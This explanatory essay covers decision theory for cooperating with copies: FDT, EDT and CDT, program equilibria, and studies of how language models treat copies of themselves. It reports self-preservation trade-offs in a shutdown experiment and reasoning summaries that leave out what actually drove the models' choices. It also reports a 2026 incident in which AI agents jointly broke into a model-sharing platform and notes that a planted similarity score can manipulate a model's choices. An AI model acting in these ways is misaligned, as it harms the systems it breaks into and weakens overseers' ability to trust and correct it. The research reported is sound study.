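The essay identifies two problems. If only the original pretends, the copy still regards the original's choice as beyond its influence, and defects. If both pretend, each imagines that it is the ideal theory and that its opponent wrongly believes the same of itself. Each expects the other to cooperate and therefore defects, so both get 1. The second argument is open to Hofstadter's objection to exploiting any difference between copies, which is that the other side has had the same thought. An ideal theory would presumably foresee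 this. The essay says the question would need a proper formal treatment.

Another exception is more likely to apply to copies than to strangers. The essay considers an agent whose approximation is built from the outputs of the other agent's, with some noise added. Suppose engineers copy an agent by recording what it would do in a million situations and training a small program to imitate it. The copy's procedure is then downstream of the original's, so an original that follows FDT could reasonably cooperate with the copy. But the original's procedure is upstream of the copy's, so a copy that reasoned for itself about FDT would lack the same reason to cooperate. A brain scan with a few missing neurons fits neither description neatly, since the machine copies the original's structure without using its outputs.

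Despite its stronger title, the essay concludes only that someone who wants a theory that reliably cooperates with similar opponents should prefer conditional probabilities to interventions. It doesn't claim that EDT is the correct theory, and it says there is no neutral measure of how well a decision theory performs.

### Sharp lines

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill criticizes the same weakness with a different argument. He imagines a lesion that inclines people to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also directly causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT treats the link between the choice and the money as merely statistical and recommends taking both boxes. In a second version, a person examines the lesion and puts the money in if it indicates that the chooser will take one box. That person is making a prediction, so FDT presumably recommends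 taking one box.

MacAskill then describes cases between these two, in which the go-between only partly understands what they are doing or doesn't understand it at all. Somewhere along this series, a tiny change must reverse FDT's advice. In the line of copies, one more random edit to the code would change that advice from cooperating with the copy to defecting against it.

EDT's advice also changes abruptly, at 5/7, so an abrupt change isn't a fault in itself. But near EDT's threshold the two options are worth almost the same, so it hardly matters which side the copy is on. Under FDT, if sameness of procedure is all or nothing, a trivial edit would reverse a large advantage. Just before the threshold, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Just after it, defecting is worth 1 to 2 points more than cooperating, depending on how likely the copy is to cooperate anyway.

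FDT can avoid this jump if the agent is merely uncertain whether the copy runs the same procedure. Let *s* be the probability that it does, and *x* the probability that the copy cooperates if it doesn't. Cooperating is then worth

3s + 3x(1 − s),

and defecting is worth

s + (1 + 4x)(1 − s).

Cooperating is better when *s* exceeds (1 + x)/(3 + x), which is 1/3 if an unrelated copy would defect and 1/2 if it would cooperate. Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibria have the same thresholds for *b*, because there too the copy either follows the original's choice or keeps its own. Here, the value of cooperating falls smoothly as *s* falls along the line of copies.

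But MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two procedures are the same, and without one there is nothing to be uncertain about. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive" abroad, they compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks nothing about the physical devices settles which description is right. He adds that, under a loose definition of running an algorithm, one physical process runs a great many algorithms at once, so some part of the American economy might be running the same algorithm as you.

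A June 2026 essay by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, applies this worry to near-copies. If a mathematical function had a different output, which is impossible, would the functions run by your brother, the next version of the same AI model, or an almost exact copy also be different? The author thinks any answer would have to rest on statistics. But if FDT counted statistical evidence, it would become a form of EDT and would advise against smoking in the lesion problem. Counting only evidence about *other algorithms* wouldn't help, because the story could include an algorithm that checks for the lesion and damages the health of anyone who has it.

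One reader of that essay replied that the two calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, since knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other will display. The same reader shows how an agent might establish such a link. Suppose the original sits in a red room and its twin in a blue one. The original's program is written in C, and the twin's is written in an invented language in which capital and small letters have swapped roles. Suppose also that the original's procedure leads it to cooperate. The steps of that computation are still valid if "red" and "blue" trade places throughout, so the procedure also leads someone in a blue room with a twin in a red one to cooperate. Translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, so the twin cooperates as well.

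This is a good answer when the copies differ only in their labels, as long as nothing in the code treats red and blue differently. It doesn't work for a copy with random edits, because no systematic translation turns the original's computation into the copy's.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to cover those copies too. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process once inputs and outputs are relabelled, as the two calculators match each other. For each candidate, it works out the best choice assuming the matching process will choose likewise, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. The agent follows CDT's recommendation unless one of these choices does better.

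The agent can use a software engineer's methods to judge whether two processes correspond. It can read the code, check whether two differently written programs do the same job, or feed both processes many inputs and look for one that gives different outputs. The processes only need to match on the decision at hand. For example, two negotiators might correspond only in how they respond to a low offer.

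The essay accepts that this agent's advice will flip more than once. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who knows only the chooser's nationality, and usually against a shrewd human judge of character. It takes one box against a full simulation, but goes back to taking both if it becomes clever enough to tell that it isn't in the simulation. The advice flips when a correspondence worth acting on appears or disappears.

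For near-copies this looks like a reasonable repair, and it brings FDT much closer to EDT. A copy with random edits never corresponds exactly to the original, so the agent must estimate how likely the copy is to match its decision, as an EDT agent does. The two theories would still disagree about the shared hardware fault, because the pragmatic agent would need to see that the fault varies with its decision, and it can't.

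### Programs that compare their code

MacAskill thinks CDT can capture much of FDT's appeal if people also use it to assess characters and dispositions. In his view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but being a cooperator may still be the best disposition, for instance if others can tell what sort of agent you are. Computer scientists have studied an extreme case of this, in which each player can fully inspect how the other makes decisions.

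*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an *open-source game* as one in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns an action. A *program equilibrium*, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program follows the rule "cooperate if your code equals mine; otherwise defect". *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls it CliqueBot. CliqueBot needs its own source code to make the comparison, which is possible because, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) notes, programmers can write programs that reproduce their own text.

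In the 5/3/1/0 game, two CliqueBots cooperate because their code is equal, and each earns 3. If one player submits a program with different code, the remaining CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets at most 1. Submitting CliqueBot is therefore the best response to CliqueBot by ordinary causal reasoning. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to submit a CliqueBot.

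This rule cooperates only with exact copies. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows how easily it fails. If one program has an added comment, which the computer skips when it runs the code, both programs find a mismatch and defect. One extra character lowers each player's score by 2 points. In the line of copies, the first would get cooperation and the second would not, even though their behaviour might otherwise be identical.

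A program can run a near-copy to see what the copy does, but if the copy's first step is to run the original, neither ever finishes. The rules then have to assign a default action, such as defecting. Programs that tried to analyse their opponents' code did poorly in a 2013 tournament. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that such analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored the opponent's code.

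### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier rule is for a program to search for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) used mathematical logic to show that programs of this kind can cooperate with each other even if their code differs.

Under this rule, the original and the copy will each cooperate if they can prove that the other will. *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic, makes both proofs possible, even though the rule looks as circular as running the other program. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

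If the statement "both programs cooperate" is provable, the original's search will find a proof that the copy cooperates, so the original will cooperate. The copy will cooperate for the same reason. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove that *if* the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable. The searches find the proof, and both programs cooperate.

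Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which showed that programs can give up after a set number of steps and still cooperate, if the limit is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes one such program, DupocBot, and notes that a pair of them is a program equilibrium. If one player replaced theirs with a defector, the other DupocBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect, so the player who switched would get 1 instead of 3.

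The original still cooperates if the copy has an added comment, because a comment doesn't change what the program does or what one can prove about it. The original also cooperates if the copy uses a different programming language or a different order of steps, as long as the limit on proof length leaves room for a slightly longer proof. Only differences that affect whether the copy provably cooperates can stop the original from cooperating.

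The programs needn't be copies to cooperate. Two strangers could write them separately, and a DupocBot will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates. The original can prove what the copy will choose from the copy's code, so it doesn't have to infer that from its own choice. But this requires all of the code and a proof about how it behaves, which would be very hard to get for a brain or a large neural network.

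### Cooperating below a cutoff

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies an arrangement that requires much less information. Each player submits a policy, which receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. The policy cooperates if the number is at or below a cutoff and defects otherwise. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that the same code base produced them both.

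In the main example, defecting gives a player 1 point, and cooperating gives the *other* player 3 points, so T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Policies differ only in their cutoffs, so the true difference between two policies is the gap between their cutoffs. Each policy receives this gap plus random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and independently for each player.

Suppose both players choose a cutoff of 1. The gap is zero and the noise is never above 1, so both policies always cooperate and both players get 3. If one player lowers their cutoff to 0.9 to defect a little more, the gap becomes 0.1. That player's policy then cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 0.9, which happens 80% of the time. The other player's policy also depends on the gap, and cooperates only if 0.1 plus the noise is at most 1, which happens 90% of the time. The player who lowered their cutoff gains 0.2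 from defecting more often but loses 0.3 because the other cooperates less, and so ends up with 2.9.

| First player's cutoff (the other's is 1) | First policy cooperates | Other policy cooperates | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 2.70 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

No other cutoff does better than 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. The equilibrium holds because a player can't become more exploitative without becoming more different, and the other policy responds to the difference.

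A player who lowers their cutoff reduces their own cooperation twice as much as the other player's, because the change both widens the gap between them and reduces the gap they will accept. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if cooperating gives the other player at least twice what a player gains by defecting. If defecting were worth 1 point and cooperating gave the other player only 1.5, a player could raise their payoff from 1.5 to 1.55 by lowering their cutoff from 1 to 0.9.

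Many worse equilibria also exist, because any shared cutoff between 0 and 1 is stable. With both cutoffs at 0.4, for example, the policies cooperate 40% of the time and each player gets 1.8. If both cutoffs are zero or below, both policies always defect.

The shape of the measurement noise affects cooperation more than its size. If the noise ranges from 0 to 10, the players can use a cutoff of 10, and everything works as before. If it follows a bell curve, very large errors are always possible, so no finite cutoff guarantees cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that full cooperation is never an equilibrium in this case. When a cooperator gives the other player exactly 2 points, the shared cutoff can't lie above the centre of the curve, so two exact copies cooperate at most half the time.

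Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the right measure of difference can support, in equilibrium, any outcome in which each player gets more than the other could force on them, including unequal outcomes. Under more natural conditions, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. These conditions include a symmetric game, actions that each add a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the other player does, and a measure under which nothing is more similar to a policy than its exact copy. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. The 5/3/1/0 game doesn't meet the fixed-amount condition, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

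### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

To find out whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder dilemma. Each action was a mathematical function, and a network cooperated to the extent that its function was close to one target and defected to the extent that it was close to another. Mutual cooperation scored each network −1, and mutual defection −5. The networks were small, with 8,964 parameters, and each saw a noisy measure of how far apart their outputs were on average. They took turns training, each adjusting itself to do as well as possible against the other's current version.

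Networks that started from random settings learned to defect. In all 26 runs, at least one of the two networks ended up below −5. This is unsurprising because cooperating with similar opponents helps only if the opponent already does the same. The best response to an opponent that ignores similarity is to defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues then gave each network preliminary training to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. This taught it to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defecting as the difference grew. After that, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The two networks in a run usually received similar payoffs.

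The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, but they quickly became less cooperative when they trained against each other, so the final cooperation was only partial. A different method, in which each network takes into account how the other will learn, sometimes produced cooperation without preliminary training, but changing the random seed could make it fail. So cooperative equilibria exist and simple methods can find them, but ordinary training against a near-copy doesn't lead to them on its own.

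### What a causal reasoner can accept

A follower of CDT has no objection to any of these arrangements if it is choosing which program or policy to submit. Submitting a more exploitative policy raises the difference score, which causes the other policy to defect more often. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the players who submit policies are in an ordinary strategic situation, so the philosophical dispute about Newcomb's problem doesn't arise for them.

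The incentive to defect returns if the policy can reconsider after seeing the score. By then, the copy has its own score, which the original can't change, so a follower of CDT would defect. Cooperation therefore holds only if the policy that produced the score also chooses the action.

The score must also be hard to fake. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a version of their example in which each player tries to make the other see a difference of zero, and sometimes succeeds. Suppose both cutoffs are 1 and the faking works with probability *f*. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1 point for defecting, plus 3 points whenever the fake succeeds, or 1 + 3*f* on average. A player who cooperates gets 3. So switching helps only if faking works more than two thirds of the time.

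If the sign of similarity has no connection to the policy, the margin disappears. Suppose each player also chooses a tag, such as a number from 1 to 100, and each policy receives only the other player's tag as input. A policy of cooperating with anyone who has the same tag is easy to exploit, because a defector can choose that tag too. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in every equilibrium of this game both players always defect. A copy's shared name, face or model number is such a tag unless something ties it to how the copy decides.

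A follower of CDT that expects to be copied tomorrow has another option, which requires no inspection. If it can permanently set itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the setting, so tonight's decision will cause both of tomorrow's choices, and it gets 3 points instead of 1. This no longer works after the copying, because the copy can't see or respond to what the original chooses. The follower of CDT will then defect even if it learns that its copy is 99% likely to choose as it does, whereas a follower of EDT would cooperate on learning this.

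## How language models treat copies of themselves

A language model's *weights* are the numbers its developers set by training, which determine how it responds to text. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and AI companies run the same weights for many users at once. Each running copy is an *instance*. If two people each have an AI agent negotiate for them, both agents may be instances of the same model. Kundu and colleagues point out that this is already common, partly because users choose from the same few leading models.

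Most of these instances are near-copies. Each has its own *context*, the text it is working from, including its instructions and the conversation so far. An instance may also run at a different numerical precision, in different software, or on a later version of the weights. The three sources of state difference from earlier sections all apply here. Differences in weights and precision come from construction, differences in instructions come from surroundings, and differences in conversation history and model version come from elapsed time.

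### Telling a model how similar the other player is

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot 3/2/1/0 prisoner's dilemma. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and sampled each decision ten times. They explained in the prompt that X described how similarly the two agents reasoned about the same strategic problem, that the other agent also saw the figure, and that each agent was trying to maximise its own points. An earlier prompt used only the phrase "you are X% similar to your opponent", which the models interpreted in at least three incompatible ways.

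When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had also found that recent models consistently defect in single-shot dilemmas. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 switched over several steps.

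The other three models behaved differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. GPT-4o chose roughly at random, cooperating only a little more often as the score rose. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but fell back to zero at higher scores.

Switching to cooperation between 60% and 80% roughly agrees with EDT. In this game, EDT recommends cooperating above 50% if a copy that doesn't match the original defects anyway, and above 75% if it does the opposite of the original. The models' written reasoning was usually based on the first assumption. A few responses used the second, including one from Claude Haiku 4.5 that gave expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting at a score of 80%.

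Kundu and colleagues used another model to look for 17 kinds of justification in this reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was an important justification for every model at every score. *Superrationality*, the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. The models that cooperated therefore mostly justified cooperation as a way to maximise their own payoff.

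Models that defected at high similarity scores often accepted that the other player was like them but concluded that both would defect. At 100%, GPT 5.4 mini reasoned that defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, and that the other player would notice this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100%. This may be why its cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, since the more alike the players are, the more confidently each can expect the other to be convinced by this dominance argument. Two instances of GPT 5.4 mini do match, so the prediction is correct, but each gets 1 point when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

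Two instances of Kimi K2.6 with the same weights and prompt can make different choices when the decision is close. In two responses at a score of 50%, the model calculated that the options were equally good. It then cooperated in one response to make mutual cooperation possible, and defected in the other because that was safer if the score was slightly wrong.

The models responded sensibly to most changes in the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 did not qualitatively change their behavior. When a cooperator gave the other player more, so that the threshold fell to 20% or 10%, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply, at about 50%, when it had more room to reason.

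The models' behaviour was less stable when Kundu and colleagues reworded the similarity score, for example from "70% similar" to "30% different", or added a third player.

| Model | Score worded as "similar" | Score worded as "different" | Public goods game with two other players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full cooperation at high scores | Largely unchanged | Mostly cooperates from 60% |
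| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full cooperation at high scores | Slightly less cooperation | Cooperates at most 42% of the time |
| Gemma 4 31B | Full cooperation at high scores | Cooperates only at 0% different | Cooperates only at 100%, and at most 42% of the time |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation | Always defects | Always defects |

The threshold in the three-player game was also 50%, so an agent using EDT should have behaved much as it did with two players. A public goods game doesn't require everyone to make the same choice, but the models may have assumed that both other players had to match theirs, which would happen only a quarter of the time at a score of 50%.

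### Where the score comes from

Kundu and colleagues next told the models that the score came from a particular test. The ten tests included moral dilemmas, a personality questionnaire, questions about decision theory, and the prisoner's dilemma itself. Two of the ten were controls, in which an outside process rolled a die or tossed a coin for each agent and ignored anything the agent wrote, so two agents' sequences can match even if the agents have nothing in common.

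The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when the scores came from dice or coins. DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, at a score of 100%.

This doesn't necessarily mean the models misunderstood randomness. After describing the dice, the prompt still stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's own, and a model may simply have believed it. That is risky, because anyone who can write the score into the prompt could get such a model to cooperate with an agent nothing like it.

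Kundu and colleagues tested how similar the models actually were by giving five of them 150 questions from each of four tests. They measured similarity mainly as the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer. They also showed each model another model's answers and explanations, but not its own answers, and asked it to judge how similar the two models were.

Nearly all the scores, measured and judged, were between 62% and 99%. The exception was measured similarity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where the models' answers often differed. The models still judged themselves highly similar there. Measured scores varied mostly with the test, while judged scores varied mostly with which model was judging. The models' estimates fell when they were shown only answers, perhaps because two step-by-step explanations look alike to a model even when they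 lead to different answers.

These scores had a large effect on play. The same five models played each time, and only the number in the prompt changed. When the researchers told pairs their measured similarity on Humanity's Last Exam, the average payoff was 1.02, barely above the 1 point for mutual defection. The average was 1.62 when the number came from the models' own judgements from the same test, and 1.73 when it was their measured similarity on the moral dilemmas.

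None of these numbers is a good estimate of dependence. GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, was at least 62% similar to each of the others outside Humanity's Last Exam. But it defects whatever score it sees, so a model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets nothing.

Models are also poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models guessed which model had written various texts. They attributed 97.7% of the texts to the GPT and Claude families, and most of the other models rarely named themselves. A model may therefore need to be told when it is interacting with a copy of itself.

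### Shared identity and shared reasoning

A model told "you are playing yourself" might cooperate more because it favours its own kind, or because it expects a copy to reason as it does. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested these explanations separately in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. They varied whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. They seem to cooperate with copies because they expect them to make the same choice, rather than out of loyalty to the same model.

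This helps make sense of an earlier, messier result. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points a round to keep or contribute. The researchers told some models they were playing "another AI agent" and others they were playing themselves, although in the first two studies the opponent was a different model.

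In the first study, three of the four models contributed less to a supposed copy when instructed to prioritise collective welfare, and more when instructed to maximise their own points. A model that expects a copy to be as selfish or as generous as itself needs the copy's instructions as well as its name to decide whether to cooperate.

The pattern changed when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and had each model play three real copies with the same instructions. When told to prioritise mutual benefit, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if it knew the others were copies. Llama 4 contributed less when it was told to be selfish. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. The game also had repeated rounds, so players could respond to earlier contributions.

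### Continuations, forks and concern for the other

A model might also cooperate because it cares what happens to the other player. If it values the other player's points as much as its own, then in the 3/2/1/0 game mutual cooperation is worth 4 to it, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the model doesn't face a prisoner's dilemma and doesn't need to predict the other player's choice.

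*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) gives two reasons for separating concern for copies from prediction and other instrumental motives for helping them. First, these motives lead to different behaviour in new situations. A model that cares about its copies should keep helping them when their interests conflict with its own, whereas one that helps them because they share its goals should stop. Second, researchers could then look for the parts of training that produce each motive. The paper's example is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success for the group, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they valued the group's success for its own sake.

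In the experiment, a model earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for its computing. If its balance fell below zero, the environment shut it down. The model chose between two packages, each of which set the tasks and pay for both the model and another instance. The other instance made no choice and, in the basic version, was never told the model's choice.

Perrault and Wilder varied the description of the other instance. Two descriptions gave it the same weights and the same context, including the present choice, and differed only in calling it the model's "own continuation" or its "fork". They also described it as having the same weights but a different history, or different weights and a different history, sometimes adding that it had similar goals or capabilities.

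GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued other models' credits less. But it treated the continuation differently when its own survival was at stake. With a balance of 9 credits, it could either survive by taking a task that paid 1 credit or let itself be shut down so that the other instance received 10,000. It usually accepted shutdown for a continuation but almost never for a fork.

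GPT Sol 5.6 was also usually willing to let a *continuation* be shut down in exchange for 100 extra credits for itself. It was much less willing to let other counterparts be shut down, except for a model with different weights and similar capabilities. It therefore seems to have added its continuation's credits to its own and given little weight to which of the two survived.

Perrault and Wilder conclude that the model has some concern for instances it regards as close to itself, since a fork should be just as useful to it as a continuation. But "continuation" suggests a later stage of the same agent, so the model may have treated the transfer as moving credits to its own future self. In that case, its choice would not show concern for another agent. Either way, changing a single word changed the model's behaviour while the weights and history stayed the same.

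In a second version, the model's choices would be visible to models it met later. GPT Sol 5.6 gave other models more credits and more of their preferred tasks in this version, apparently to protect its reputation, but it was no more willing to be shut down for them.

A third version tested whether models consider that their copies will probably choose as they do. The prompt said that many models were going through the same environment, and that each model's reward was the number of credits it earned, averaged over many runs. A policy of helping copies could then raise a model's own reward, because its copies would probably follow the same policy. GPT Sol 5.6 instead became much less cooperative and mostly took whatever credits it could get immediately. It still placed some value on credits for its continuation and for models with similar goals.

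GLM 5.3 behaved much like GPT Sol 5.6. It showed some concern for keeping every kind of counterpart running, gave more to less similar models when its choices were public, and cooperated less in the third version.

Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other model. It valued their credits as much as its own, accepted shutdown to keep them running, and refused to let them be shut down for its own gain. The main exception was a model that had spent its spare resources on video games. Making Fable's choices public had little effect on them. Similarity affected its choices only in the third version, where it valued credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models. It also became more willing to let copies be shut down for credits. Of the three models, only Fable showed signs of the kind of coordination expected from a model that reasons that its copies will choose as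 it does.

Perrault and Wilder relied on the models' choices rather than their explanations because the explanations were incomplete. GPT Sol 5.6's reasoning summaries sometimes contained almost no sign of the factor that had changed its behaviour, so the justifications in the similarity experiments also need some caution. The setting was also obviously artificial, and 19% of GLM 5.3's basic responses mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation. Perrault and Wilder expect current models to act differently under other framings and offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying later models.

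### How often copies actually agree

Most of these experiments measure how a model responds to a description of the other player, not whether the two players' choices depend on each other. A model may cooperate because it read that the other player is "90% similar", even though that player always defects, or it may defect against a copy that would have matched its choice.

Even perfect agreement between two instances would not settle whether one's choice is evidence about the other's. Two instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro that see the same similarity score will both defect if it is low and both cooperate if it is high, but anyone who already knows the score and the point at which DeepSeek switches learns nothing more about one choice from the other. Each instance sees the score, but its switching point may not be available to it until it has finished reasoning, so its own choice can still be evidence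 about the copy's.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often separate instances agree, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. They gave 16 models 12 questions, which asked for things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Each model answered each question 50 times, with no memory shared between runs. In one version, any valid answer was acceptable. In the others, the prompt promised a reward for matching another player's answer or for differing from it.

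| | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Instances of the same model agreed far more often than people did, even when agreeing lost them the reward. They often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. Gemma3-27B gave matching answers 93% of the time when rewarded for differing, about as often as when rewarded for matching. Exploiting a copy is also difficult because the copy is likely to make the same choice.

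Shared weights explain part of this agreement. With no incentive, two instances of one model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 36% for pairs drawn from all 16 models. Giving the instances different personas reduced agreement, and so did raising the temperature, which makes each answer more random. Telling a model that it was playing an identical copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on its answers.

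These figures are agreement rates, which don't measure dependence. Each answer was an independent draw from the model's usual distribution of answers. If that distribution is known, one instance's answer is no evidence about another's, just as with the two programs that each cooperated with probability 0.9. To estimate dependence, researchers would have to give pairs of instances many different dilemmas and control for the information the instances already had about their own tendencies.

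A model can get better evidence by watching the other player. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that inferred similarity from behaviour. Kundu and colleagues explain that these agents saw either a complete history of their games with each other or records of both playing the same computer-controlled opponents. The second kind of record is especially useful because the two agents can't have influenced each other's moves.

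Agents that planned ahead consistently came to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a theoretical agent that is uncertain about its own decision procedure and predicts its own actions as well as its environment. If it has inferred that the other player behaves similarly, then its own inclination to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too. This reasoning is close to evidential decision theory (EDT). It works only while the agent still has something to learn about itself. It also requires past games to resemble the present one, since two agents may make the same choices for many easy rounds and then choose differently when the stakes change.

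### New versions of a model

Instances of different model versions can make very different choices, even if they share a name and a developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games, and most of the relevant games were repeated. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

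Size accounts for some of the OpenAI decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. But Google's rise occurred within one product line, and Affonso found that neither capability improvements nor announced training changes predicted such shifts. If Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash each chose independently at their usual rates, they would agree only 44% of the time. Under the same assumption, two instances of GPT-5 Nano would agree 97% of the time, but only because they almost never cooperate.

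One model's cooperation rate can also change between kinds of game. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than half of the repeated games but defected essentially every time in the single-shot dilemma when the prompt didn't mention similarity. *More at Stake* (2026) found that the scale of the payoffs and the language of the prompt affected cooperation in repeated dilemmas. When no payoff was above 1, all five models in that study cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more with the cooperative persona.

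Later versions may also reason differently about copies. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view EDT more favourably. If an older instance leans towards CDT and its successor towards EDT, the successor may cooperate because it expects the two to choose alike, while the older one may defect.

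## Weighing the factors in an actual decision

An agent about to play against its copy needs estimates of q_C and q_D, and no experiment on twins, strangers or language models supplies them ready-made. It can build them up in five steps:

1. Write down the payoffs and work out the threshold.
2. List the differences between the two agents in construction, surroundings and history.
3. Strike out the differences that would not enter the reasoning.
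4. Estimate q_C and q_D separately.
5. Find out how far the estimates can move before the answer changes.

The steps are for an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what the other agent will choose, since an agent that follows CDT defects whatever the estimates are. The main danger is overestimating how alike the two agents are, because people and language models both tend to do this.

### Payoffs and motives

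The payoffs should reflect how much the original values each outcome, including any concern it has for the copy. Its earlier choices at similar stakes are good evidence of these values, but they can mislead, because an agent may have cooperated earlier for reasons unrelated to dependence.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a dilemma that two players face only once. *Kindness* is caring what happens to the other player. *Correlation* means your decision is evidence about theirs because the two decisions have something in common. *Reciprocity* means your decision is evidence about what they predicted you would do, which matters if they cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate.

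Christiano imagines two civilisations that glimpse each other once through a wormhole, with one person from each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives you a 1% chance of dying, and defecting gives the other person a 2% chance. He measures correlation and reciprocity in the same units as dependence, and kindness as the weight you give the other person's survival relative to your own. To a good approximation, you should cooperate if the three add up to more than one half. Someone with a kindness of 0.6 should therefore cooperate even if the other player's choice has no connection with theirs.

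In the million-dollar game, an original needs very little concern for its copy to justify cooperating. Cooperating costs the original $1,000 and gives the copy $1,000,000, so an original that values the copy's dollar at more than a tenth of a cent should cooperate even if the copy is tossing a coin. In the 5/3/1/0 game, the original should cooperate if the weight it places on the copy's payoff, relative to its own, exceeds (1 + x)/(4 − x), where x is the copy's chance of cooperating. This threshold is 1/4 if the copy is sure to defect and 2/3 if it is sure to cooperate.

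One way to separate the motives is to replace the copy's decision with a coin toss while still paying the copy. If the original keeps cooperating, it is acting out of kindness. A test for reciprocity would vary how much the copy can learn about the original before it chooses. Christiano doubts that reciprocity alone would often be a strong motive, because it requires much better predictions than people can now make about each other.

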